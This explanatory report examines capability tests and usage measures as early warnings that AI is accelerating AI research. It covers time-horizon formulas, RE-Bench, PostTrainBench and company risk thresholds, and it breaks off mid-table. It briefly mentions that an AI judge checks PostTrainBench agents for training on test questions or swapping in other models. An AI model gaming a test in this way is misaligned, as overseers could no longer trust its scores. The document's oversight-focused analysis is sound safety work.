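# Capability tests and usage measures as early warnings of AI research acceleration

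## What are the two kinds of warning signal, and what are they meant to detect?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI research and development, from writing code to choosing experiments. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI already use their existing models to help build new ones. If this speeds up their research, better models will arrive sooner, and those models may speed it up again. Governments and the companies themselves want early warning of AI research acceleration, which is an increase in the pace of AI progress over an earlier baseline. Researchers have proposed two kinds of warning signal. A capability test is a controlled test of what an AI system can do, such as a set of research engineering tasks. A usage measure is a measure of the work AI systems actually do inside a company, such as the share of its new code that they wrote.

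### What AI research consists of

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into four stages. First, researchers think of an idea, such as that a different mix of training data will make a model better at mathematics, and decide to prioritise it over others. Second, they design an experiment, which in practice means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating a dataset. Third, they run the experiment, which can take a single command or involve spreading a job over many machines and watching it for signs of failure. Finally, they analyse the results, which usually suggest the next idea.

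Jobs at the companies are divided along roughly the same lines. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It distinguishes research engineers, who write code, fix bugs and keep experiments from crashing, from research scientists, who form hypotheses, interpret odd results and decide which projects get computing power. It also ranks the tasks roughly by their difficulty for AI, with engineering the easiest, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas and setting a whole research direction.

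AI first helped at the bottom of that ladder. One machine learning researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of an AI company described generating around a thousand training environments (simulated settings in which a model learns by trial and error), far more than he could have made alone. AI also seems to be starting to help higher up. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that by November 2026 AI systems were proposing and testing their own ideas in some projects, while people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

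Automation comes in degrees, from a chatbot that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that run the whole pipeline. People often call the far end, where no human needs to step in, recursive self-improvement (RSI). But companies define the term differently, and Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* notes that some of them apply it to any feedback from AI on model improvement. We learn very little when a company using that loose definition announces that RSI has begun.

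### Acceleration, and how much of it AI causes

Acceleration is the current rate of progress divided by an earlier rate. If the best models used to gain ten points a year on some fixed index and now gain twenty, progress has accelerated by 2x. People also use "2x" for the size of an improvement, which can be large without any acceleration. Chan and colleagues give the example of a benchmark score that takes half as much computing power to reach this year as last year, which they call a 2x improvement in compute efficiency. If the requirement also halved in each of the two previous years, the acceleration is 1x, meaning that progress has not sped up.

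The multiple also depends on the baseline. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and found that the pace had roughly doubled. That finding, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* shortens this to "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The two baselines are close enough here, but they could give different multiples in a period when the pace was already changing.

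A faster pace of AI development can have many causes besides AI itself, such as more computing power, more staff or a new training method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. This doesn't show how much AI systems contributed to the research behind those models. A warning that AI is speeding up its own development has to isolate the part of the speed-up that AI causes, called the AI-attributable part. METR tried to do this, and judged that AI use probably accounted for most of Anthropic's speed-up by October 2026 but that other causes likely played a large role in late 2025.

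Measuring AI's contribution to a speedup requires a convention for how causes combine. Suppose the pace of AI research has doubled and AI deserves half the credit. If the causes add, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.5x. If they multiply, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.4x. The difference is small for a doubling but grows quickly for larger speedups.

Automation can go a long way without much acceleration. Toner and colleagues define AI R&D automation as any use of AI that accelerates progress, but whether AI use accelerates progress is what an early warning has to find out. Chan and colleagues' definition, the use of AI to carry out parts of the pipeline, is more useful here because it leaves that question open. The standard reason to doubt that automation will bring much acceleration is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science: speeding up one component of a system has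 diminishing returns, because the other components soon limit the overall speed. If coding fills 40 days of a 100-day project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 64 days, a speed-up of about 1.6x. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would still take 60 days, a speed-up of about 1.7x.

Anthropic's figures show the same gap between output and pace. The company reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Some researchers expect the remaining bottlenecks to disappear one after another as models improve, so that a 20% boost becomes 10x and then 100x. Workshop participants disagreed about this, and Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the question in advance, since each camp can explain away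 the other's evidence.

### Three kinds of indicator

An indicator is any quantity that someone tracks. Capability tests and usage measures are the two candidate warning signals, and a third kind of indicator measures the acceleration in AI research that they should predict.

The best-known capability test for AI research measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. When Chan and colleagues wrote, the most advanced model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take expert human coders an hour and ten minutes. Such tests are repeatable and outsiders can run many of them, but they have two persistent weaknesses. One is the elicitation gap, the difference between what a model does on a test and what it could do with better tools, prompting, budget or training. The other is saturation, which happens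 when models score so high on a test that it no longer distinguishes between them. For example, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, saturated all of the company's cybersecurity evaluations.

One usage measure is Anthropic's September 2026 figure that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's model research and development. According to Mint, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. The figure describes real work, which no benchmark can, but it depends on how the company divides its work into tasks and on who decides that Claude has done most of one.

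A pace measure is an estimate of how fast capabilities are improving. Epoch AI fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to the history of each of its four metrics and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. If a bending curve predicts better than a straight line, progress has probably sped up. Pace measures often use the same benchmark scores that serve as capability tests, but they track the slope across many models' scores. They come closest to measuring acceleration directly, but they are poorly suited to giving advance notice of it, because estimating a slope takes several scores and detecting a change in slope takes several more.

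None of these indicators is yet a trigger, which is an indicator with a set level at which someone must act. "Claude leads 26% of the work" becomes a trigger only when somebody has written down that at, say, 50% the company must pause or tell a regulator. It is hard to define that level in words that two readers will apply in the same way. Anthropic has an "early warning threshold" for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR had the private version of the risk report and much other internal data. If a reviewer with that access will say only that a crossing is "plausible", the threshold only partly works as a trigger.

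### Leading and lagging

A leading indicator changes before the event of interest, and a lagging indicator changes after it. The terms come from the study of business cycles. Building permits, for example, usually change direction before the economy as a whole, and the average length of unemployment usually does so after it.

In the debate about AI research, people tend to treat each signal as permanently leading or lagging. Toner and colleagues write that benchmarks can lead "because capabilities precede adoption", and that information about usage inside companies trails. Both statements are right if the event to be detected is adoption. Engineers won't hand a model their training scripts until it can repair one, and a count of the handovers rises only once they happen.

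When the event to be detected is acceleration, a usage measure that lags capability can still lead the measured pace of progress, perhaps by many months. Work that AI systems do in March may go into experiments that finish in May. The results shape a model that the company trains over the summer and tests in the autumn. Even then, one high score could be luck, and it takes a few more to be sure that the trend has steepened. Some of this lead is only a delay in measurement, though. The research itself may have sped up back in March, in which case the usage measure picked up the acceleration roughly as it happened, well before benchmarks could confirm it.

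Usage also doesn't always give early warning of faster research. If AI takes over work that wasn't holding the research up, usage rises but the pace stays the same. The pace can also rise before AI systems do much of the research, if a new training method raises it, as happened with reasoning models.

Whether a signal comes early also depends on whether the event of concern is acceleration or full automation. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and objected that the company's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. It asked the company to report evidence that would serve as "more leading indicators" alongside its staff surveys. A doubling in the pace of research is an early sign of full automation, but it comes too late to warn a regulator who is worried about the doubling itself. Tests have a related problem with the most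 advanced tasks, such as setting a research direction, on which Toner and colleagues expect little data until shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, they suggest watching how quickly models progress through less advanced ones.

Governments care about all this because they see the newest models late and may have less time to respond than they are used to. Companies often use a model in their own work, known as internal deployment, before any public release, so models that nobody outside has tested can speed up research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models behind the speed-up that METR described at Anthropic were unreleased, and three of them had finished training between July and October 2026. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in response to METR's findings that outside observers and policymakers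 find it difficult to get a strong sense of the rate of progress, because most of the research happens within the companies. AISI warns that such speed-ups could outrun the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards, and Chan and colleagues point out that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology. People inside the companies share the concern. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, records that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. If research moves twice as fast, a dangerous capability that was two years off is one year off, and the lead time of any alarm, the interval between the alarm and the event it warns of, can shrink too.

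## How long before acceleration should each signal move?

AI speeds up AI research through a chain of events. A model gains a skill, its developer sets it up to use the skill and deploys it internally, staff give it real work, research output rises, and better models follow. Capability tests track the start of this chain, measures of usage track the middle, and measures of research pace track the end. How much warning each signal gives depends on how long the steps take and how soon anyone publishes the results.

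### From a new skill to a better model

A company can test a model as soon as training ends, but a high score doesn't mean that the model does usable work. According to METR's *Notes*, a list of short research updates, software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed a standard benchmark's automated checks.

The developer then has to give the model the tools it needs to use its skill. *When AI builds itself* describes a chatbot period at Anthropic, starting in 2023, when staff generated short snippets of code and copied them into text editors. The amount of code merged per engineer at Anthropic stayed flat through 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code itself, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Models and tools improved together, so we can't tell from this record how much of the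 delay came from waiting for better tools and how much from waiting for better models.

A company can start using a new model internally within weeks of finishing its training. According to The Indian Express, the newest model behind Anthropic's speed-up finished training in September or October, and METR assessed the company's research as of October.

Usage measures start to move once staff hand work over to models. This can happen slowly, as people learn which tasks a model does reliably, or very fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

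Extra research output turns into better models only after experiments and training. Training runs can take three months or more, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. Developers can partly avoid this delay by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run. They can also use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture.

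Measures of the pace of progress move last. In April 2026, alongside its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a check on whether its capability trend had steepened. thezvi pointed out in *Claude Mythos #3* that the check was backward-looking, and that any effect of using Mythos would appear only a few months later.

Publication adds its own delay. METR's review of the risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. Some readings never become public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

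### The lead time of a capability test

If time horizons grow exponentially, they double at regular intervals, and the lead time of a test is the number of doublings between the alarm and the acceleration, multiplied by the time each doubling takes:

**lead time = doubling time × log2(horizon at which acceleration occurs ÷ horizon at which the alarm is set)**

Suppose, for illustration, that horizons double every 4 months, a regulator sets the alarm at 8 hours, and research speeds up when the best models reach 64 hours. Going from 8 to 64 hours takes three doublings, so the lead time is 12 months.

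With a fourfold elicitation gap, a model that scores 8 hours on the test could really manage 32. Only one doubling then remains when the alarm goes off, and the lead time falls to 4 months. A doubling time of 2 months halves both lead times. The last column of the table subtracts a reporting delay of 4 months, close to the sixteen weeks in METR's case.

| Doubling time | Elicitation gap | Lead time | Lead time after a 4-month reporting delay |
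|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | none | 12 months | 8 months |
| 4 months | fourfold | 4 months | none |
| 2 months | none | 6 months | 2 months |
| 2 months | fourfold | 2 months | alarm comes 2 months late |

The reporting delay doesn't shrink when models improve faster, so it takes up a growing part of the lead time. A company can avoid most of this delay by reading its own test results, but a government that waits for a published review can't.

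The weakest number in the example is the 64 hours, because nobody knows at what horizon research will speed up. In a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, one forecaster guessed that AI companies' research would speed up around 2x once models had horizons of about six months, or roughly 1,000 working hours. If the alarm stayed at 8 hours and the doubling time at 4 months, the lead time would be about 28 months. The forecaster expected such models in early 2028. The doubling METR found at Anthropic came more than a year earlier. Not all of it was due to AI, but it suggests that the six-month guess was too high or that horizons grew faster than the forecaster assumed.

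Errors in the horizons have a limited effect because the formula counts doublings. If the true threshold is 32 hours instead of 64, the alarm gives 4 months less warning, which is one doubling time. A constant elicitation gap does no harm if the regulator reads both horizons off the same test, since it lowers both by the same factor. The gap becomes a problem if it has widened since the regulator chose the threshold.

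The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, which is its assumption most likely to fail when AI starts to speed up research. If the three doublings from 8 to 64 hours took 4, 3 and 2 months, the lead time would be 9 months instead of 12. Slow adoption would lengthen the lead time. If staff take months to start using a new model, the best model's horizon will have grown further by the time research speeds up, so the threshold will turn out to be higher.

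### Why heavy usage need not mean fast progress

A similar calculation shows what a usage measure implies about speed. Suppose that AI leads a share *f* of the work and does it *s* times faster than people did, while people do the rest *a* times faster because AI assists them. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1−f)/a for the people's part and f/s for the AI's part. The speed-up is the inverse of the total:

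**speed-up = 1 / ((1−f)/a + f/s)**

This is Amdahl's law with an allowance for AI assistance on the work people still do. For illustration, Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26% of its model research can be treated as a share of the time the work used to take. Even if Claude does its part instantly, the speed-up is 1.35x when *a* is 1, because the remaining 74% takes as long as before. A 2x speed-up would require AI assistance to make people about 1.48 times as fast at everything else.

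The result depends heavily on *a*, which a count of AI-led work leaves out. If AI assistance made everyone twice as fast, a company could double its speed with AI leading none of the work. According to The Indian Express' summary of METR's findings, most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from researchers using AI as an assistant, so the share of work that Claude leads would have reflected only part of it.

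Estimates of *a* are poor. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3x by March 2025 and 2x by March 2026. Using those figures as *a*, the formula would give speed-ups of 1.8x and 2.7x. But METR had doubts about the size of the answers, and its own staff gave the lowest of any group, possibly because they had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate what AI does for them. In one METR trial, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The survey answers also cover a worker's whole job, including the parts that AI leads, so using them as *a* counts some of the gain twice.

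The share *f* can mislead too, because AI systems also do work nobody would otherwise have done. Kwa (2026) gives examples from his colleagues at METR, such as building a tool to visualise the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Such work raises any count of AI-written code but does little for the research.

AI systems may also take the easy tasks first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. So far AI has mostly made the easier improvements. If people would soon have made them anyway, AI can make many autonomous contributions while adding little to overall progress.

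### Computing power as a limit

Research doesn't speed up as much as staff do, because they need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power on experimental runs and only 10% on final training runs.

A simple model multiplies the two inputs, each raised to an exponent that reflects how much it counts. If labour and computing power count equally, both exponents are one half. The pace then rises with the square root of labour, so doubling it at fixed computing power takes four times as much effective labour. Adding this to the previous example, again with illustrative numbers and with Claude doing its 26% instantly, gives the following:

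| Gain from assistance (*a*) | Speed-up of the staff's work | Pace of research at fixed computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35x | 1.16x |
| 1.48 | 2x | 1.41x |
| 2 | 2.7x | 1.64x |
| 2.96 | 4x | 2x |

So the assistance needed to double the pace is twice what the first calculation implied.

Kwa applied the same reasoning to Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI sped up nothing else. Under a standard economic model, eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive. Kwa found that this estimate barely changes if he assumes instead that extra code can replace other research work, or that it is of little use without more of that work.

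He then used exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, which he took from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. With these exponents, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up research by only about 1.8x, and doubling the pace would require them to be about 3.5 times as productive. Kwa thinks this would basically require AI to do more than 90% of the coding. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. Kwa himself notes that AI may write longer code for the same purpose. If it writes 1.83 times as many lines, a rough estimate from a small METR trial, the gain per researcher drops to around 2x.

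These exponents can also be used to check companies' claims. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt suggests reading this literally to mean that the company would be indifferent between having the model and having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now. On his exponents, that much labour would more than double the pace of research. Yet Anthropic said at the time that it was "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI. The staff's figure was probably too high, or labour affects the pace of research less than Greenblatt assumes.

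The limit matters less if a company buys more computing power as its staff speed up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do so, since researchers who produce more ideas need more experiments to test them. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with the 80% estimate he attributes to METR. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but training compute is separate from the computing power used to run experiments.

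Growth in computing power can also make a trigger late. Anthropic's threshold counts only the doubling that AI causes. Kwa imagines that computing power grows eightfold over two years while researchers become 3.5 times as productive. By his calculation, AI research would be 5.1 times as fast when the company reached the threshold. His calculation leaves out the effect of new ideas getting harder to find, which would lower the figure, perhaps by a lot.

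### Can the speed-up sustain itself?

A doubling of the pace could be a one-off gain or the start of continued acceleration, and how much time remains after an alarm depends on which of these it is. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists that includes METR researchers, worked out the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating without outside increases in staff or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

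In their model, more capable AI makes research more productive. The research improves algorithms, so that a given amount of training computing power produces a more capable model, and the loop starts again. An elasticity measures the strength of each link: the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of three factors:

- the return to research, meaning how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find
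- the response of research effort to AI capability
- the response of AI capability to better algorithms

Progress speeds up by itself if the product is above 1, but if it is below 1, progress slows unless people, data or computing power keep growing.

The researchers estimated the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimated the response of capability to algorithms at about 6.5, measuring capability on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The response of research effort therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15%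 more productive.

The researchers estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the evidence for any gain from AI was inconclusive. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The fourfold figure is the same staff estimate that Greenblatt examined, and the researchers consider it very likely too high. It also describes people's productivity, which rises more than the productivity of research as a whole.

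But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. The Indian Express reported that by the autumn, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At 15% a point, productivity doubles every five points, so the reported gain would clear the threshold if the newer model scored fewer than five points above Mythos 5. But informal polls of staff are weak evidence.

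The threshold is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues, in their paper on an intelligence explosion, cite estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Those values lower the threshold from 15% to between 8% and 13%, a range that includes the estimated 9%. They also calculate that, with returns that high and no other bottleneck, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half after full automation.

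Other bottlenecks seem likely. Cunningham and colleagues list five: human labour (if AI lacks the judgement for some parts of research), computing power for experiments, computing power for running the AI researchers, computing power for training, and data. Any of these can weaken one link in the loop while the other links speed up.

The result could be a "growth spurt", an acceleration that fades. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by 45%. Making it free would save only another 5% of the original total, because the other process still costs the same. AI may cause such spurts where checking results takes few resources, as in making models run more efficiently, and stall where checking takes many, as in designing new architectures.

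The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might get much better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising algorithms and mathematics, while improving more slowly at work with messier goals. An index made up mostly of easily checked benchmarks would then overstate how much had changed for the rest of the economy.

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress is the least certain. They called their calibration "very loose" and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better data would help, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much AI companies spend running AI systems for their own research, which their method needs to estimate that link.

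## What can capability tests show before AI does the work?

A company can test a new model's research skills before its staff give the model any real work. What the company can learn about research from the score depends on which tasks the test's designers chose, how they score the results and which people they compare the model with.

### Building a test of research skill

In one of the simplest capability tests, Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. The score is the speed-up over the original. Claude models reached about 3x in May 2025 and about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

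Most test designers need tasks that resemble research but have results someone can check, so tests favour engineering problems with a numerical score. For a human baseline, they have to find people with the right skills, set a time limit and give participants a reason to try hard. Because a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, designers also have to run it several times and report an average score or a success rate, meaning the share of attempts that reach a set threshold.

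The weakness of Anthropic's task is that it has only one human baseline, a day's skilled work. The May 2025 model fell short of that baseline and the April 2026 model far exceeded it, but we don't know how long a person would need to reach 52x, or whether anyone could. The figure also doesn't mean that research runs 52 times faster. Engineers have usually already tuned the code that trains a frontier model, so there is much less left to gain.

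### From RE-Bench to PostTrainBench

Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench, an early test of AI research engineering, in November 2024. It has seven open-ended tasks, such as speeding up a training script or using small experiments to choose the settings for a large training run. The human comparison comes from 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. A score of 0 matches the starting code, and a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents because they made much better use of the extra time.

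Newer models have surpassed that result. RE-Bench is now part of the larger task suite used in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). On that suite, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours. No RE-Bench expert spent that long on a single attempt. The suite also contains ordinary software tasks, so this isn't a direct rerun of RE-Bench.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents can do a larger part of the research process, post-training, which turns a base model that merely continues text into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small base model, a benchmark to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a processor common in AI research, but no starter code, data or settings. Four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 tasks, covering mathematics, science, coding, creative writing,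 health advice and function calling (giving correctly formatted commands to other software). The agent may not train on the test questions or swap in a different model. An AI judge checks for both, and a run that fails the check gets the base model's score.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B, a base model from Google, to write Python functions. Its first attempt, on about 203,000 examples, ran out of time after nearly six hours with 38% done. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished the training, found a missing configuration file and used the remaining time for another round. The base model solved none of the test problems, and the trained model solved 37%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

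To combine the seven benchmarks into one score, Rank and colleagues compare each base model with its official version, which its developer has post-trained. They weight each benchmark by the inverse of the gap between the two:

**weight of a benchmark = 1 ÷ (official models' score − base models' score)**

With these weights, the share of the overall gap that an agent closes equals the plain average of the shares it closes on the seven benchmarks. Base models scored 7.5% overall and official models 51.1%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, so it closed 36% of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, closed about 6%, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, closed 22%.

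The average combines very different results across tasks. Opus 4.6 closed 89% of the gap on function calling but only 12% on competition mathematics and 9% on creative writing. Some of the gains may also have come from teaching the models the expected answer format, since the base models scored 18.1% without any training when given a few worked examples.

The comparison with humans is also imprecise. The official models come from teams of experts who spent thousands of GPU hours, which makes the agents' task look harder. But those teams wanted a model that was good at many things, whereas an agent had only one benchmark to improve. This probably explains why GPT-5.1 Codex Max got Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling when Google's own version scored 67%. A fairer baseline would be an engineer with the same ten hours, processor and single goal.

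Later agents score much higher. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) includes results for Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5%, closing 79% of the gap between the base model (4.5%) and the official one (44.8%). It beat the official model on function calling, 93.5% to 84%, but was far behind on creative writing, 13.6% to 49.2%. These scores aren't comparable with the 23.2%, which is an average over all four base models.

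The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself, so a PostTrainBench score can rise without any change to the model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% with OpenAI's own agent software and 7.7% with an open-source alternative, barely above the untrained base models. Anyone who had tried only the open-source version would have concluded that the model couldn't do post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several later systems that raised scores by adding structure to the agent's work, such as sharing useful datasets between attempts or making planning, training and evaluation explicit steps.

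### METR's time horizon

RE-Bench and PostTrainBench each have their own scale, so a regulator can't use either to judge how close AI is to doing a month of research. METR's time horizon measures many kinds of tasks on one scale, the time they take a skilled human.

METR first paid people to do the tasks, with a bonus for speed or success. According to a blog review of METR's method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, people failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR measured a task's length as the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. Leaving out the failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the average excludes the people who would have needed longest. The models then tried the same tasks with no time limit and a generous allowance of text.

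Finally METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task:

**ln(chance of success ÷ chance of failure) = β × log2(h ÷ t)**

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and the model has even odds. For example, if *h* is 5 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 25-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is then one hour, compared with a 50% horizon of five hours, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

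The table gives some 50% horizons. The GPT-2 figure comes from METR's original suite, and the others come from the larger suite that METR introduced in January 2026.

| Model | Date of release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
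| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected its model, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. The figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 predate the correction.

METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to add longer ones. Even the new suite has few tasks that the latest models fail, and METR considers the suite's measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

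Estimates of how fast horizons grow depend on where the trend starts. METR first estimated, in March 2025, that horizons doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 it put the doubling time at 89 days, about three months, for models since 2024, and at 131 days, a little over four months, for models since 2023. Later estimates are closer to the slower figure. AISI estimated 4.2 months in May 2026, using the 80% horizon, and Anthropic wrote of a doubling "roughly every four months" in June. METR's correction explains little of the difference, because it adds only a few days to the doubling time. The 20% cut is about a third of one doubling, and horizons had doubled about eight times since the start of 2024.

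Time horizons grow 16-fold in a year if they double every three months, and eightfold if they double every four. An alarm set three doublings before the acceleration would give 9 months of warning at the faster rate and 12 at the slower one. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth at about 10x a year, compared with about 3x before 2024. Its argument for a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 is that recent growth came from shifting computing power into reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), a shift that can't continue at the same rate once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of the budget.

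### How the companies word their thresholds

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published thresholds for AI research, and they rely on tests to different degrees.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets out two ways to cross the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the acceleration, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

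Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress would mean. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve 3x in a normal year, effective scale grows 9x. At double the rate, it would grow 81x in a year, as much as it normally would in two.

Anthropic has reworded its AI research threshold several times. When it added the threshold in October 2024, it also stopped using tests chosen in advance, because it thought they could miss new risks or be too cautious. Instead it required an affirmative case that its models were far enough from the threshold. In the July 2026 revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold isn't crossed if AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slow it down so that the overall pace is flat. Its reason was that the flat trend might simply continue. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult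 to operationalize".

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind, has two levels. A model reaches the first when Google has used it to accelerate AI development and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. The first level has no numerical threshold, so readers could easily disagree about whether a model has reached it.

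Google uses both tests and its own record of faster research as evidence for both levels. It doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it treats its own researchers' experience as a good guide to what a model can do for research. In most other fields, other people may work harder than Google's testers to get a dangerous skill out of a model, so a cautious tester has to assume that the test understates the risk. Google also expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into workflows and not from the model alone, which is a reason to distrust tests of a single model.

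OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post from the time, reproduces the "High" level for self-improvement, at which a model helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with the researchers' 2024 baseline. The "Critical" level is fully automated AI research. Its leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent, and its lagging indicator is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Under the framework, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

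The leading indicator in OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, a superhuman research scientist, is vague. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that models already outperform people at narrow tasks, and that OpenAI gives no criterion for how a superhuman research scientist would differ from these models.

| Company | What crosses the threshold | Evidence |
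|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost | Judgement of capability, with tests as one input |
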